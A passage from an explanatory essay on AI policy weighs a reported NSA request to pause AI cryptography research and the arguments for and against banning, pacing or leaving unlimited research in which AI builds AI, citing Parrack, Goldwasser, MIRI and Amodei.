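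The American government has also tried asking companies to pause research. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

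In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

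Her argument is persuasive for cryptography, where defenders must find weaknesses before they can fix them. It applies less well to a closed loop, because researchers can also study its dangers without running one. The episode also shows that a government can ask for restraint within days, without a new law, but that companies may choose milder restraint than the government requested.

### Objections and replies

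The most common objection is that limits would help rivals who cheat. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. Suppose American companies devoted 15% of theirs to capability research and China devoted 64%. If China's total is one unit, the Americans would be using 1.35 units for research and China 0.64. But if five American companies shared the 1.35 equally, each would have 0.27, less than half of what China could put into a single project. Parrack discusses this possibility and the danger that export controls might fail.

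Chinese companies also learn from American ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less to copy or steal. This suggests that the United States could delay for some months without losing its lead. Lifland thinks a delay of many years is needed, which is longer than the American lead would last, so he wants a deal with China.

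Delay also deprives people of benefits. Amodei, who supports pacing, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a good future with AI is worth a hundred times what people would lose in one year of delay. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of that future by more than one percentage point. Someone dying now could reasonably reject that calculation. A cap on research has an advantage here because it would let companies use more of their chips to serve patients and scientists with existing models.

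A third worry is that limits would concentrate power. Big companies can afford licences and auditors more easily than small ones, and an agency that can block a model could do so to punish the president's critics. The NSA's reported request would have restricted sensitive research to a small group working with an intelligence agency. Amodei suggests safeguards against political favouritism, and his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, if one company got a closed loop working long before anyone else.

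Enforcement could require a lot of surveillance, depending on how long the limits have to last. Police and foreign spies, as well as auditors, would be interested in logs of who used a model and for what. Today, governments could reduce this problem by monitoring a few large data centres and publishing only totals. But if falling costs eventually let thousands of groups run a dangerous closed loop, enforcing a permanent ban could mean monitoring many ordinary computers.

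### A ban, pacing or no limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, sets out one of the most detailed proposals for a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The case for such a ban is that nobody can yet show that a much more capable system would be safe, and that a prohibition leaves companies less to argue about than a safety assessment does. The ban would have to last until someone could show this, which might take decades, and it would be very hard to enforce if a major country stayed outside.

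A narrower ban could cover only the closed loop and still allow AI research that people direct. Governments might agree to this sooner because companies would lose less, but inspectors would have to check whether people were really making the decisions.

Supporters of pacing want to keep AI's benefits but slow its development when the dangers get ahead of the safeguards. Leicht argues that it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, whereas pacing lets governments speed up or slow down as circumstances change. The main weakness of pacing is that the measures now proposed may be too small. For example, a waiting period that gains two months will not be enough if solving alignment takes ten years.

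Opponents of any limits argue that regulators often know too little to make good decisions, that delay leads to deaths, and that less careful countries may go ahead anyway. Barnett and colleagues would add that barriers can only postpone what is coming. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, NVIDIA head Jensen Huang dissented when other industry leaders backed Amodei's September call. A slowdown might leave NVIDIA with unsold chips, but someone with no financial interest could also oppose limits if they thought the danger was small.

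The choice depends mostly on how dangerous a closed loop would be and how long it would take to make one safe. If the danger is small, even a short delay may do more harm than good. If it is large but a year or two of work would greatly reduce it, as Amodei believes, the United States might gain enough time through domestic caps and waiting periods. If the work would take ten years, these measures could at best give it time to negotiate a treaty.
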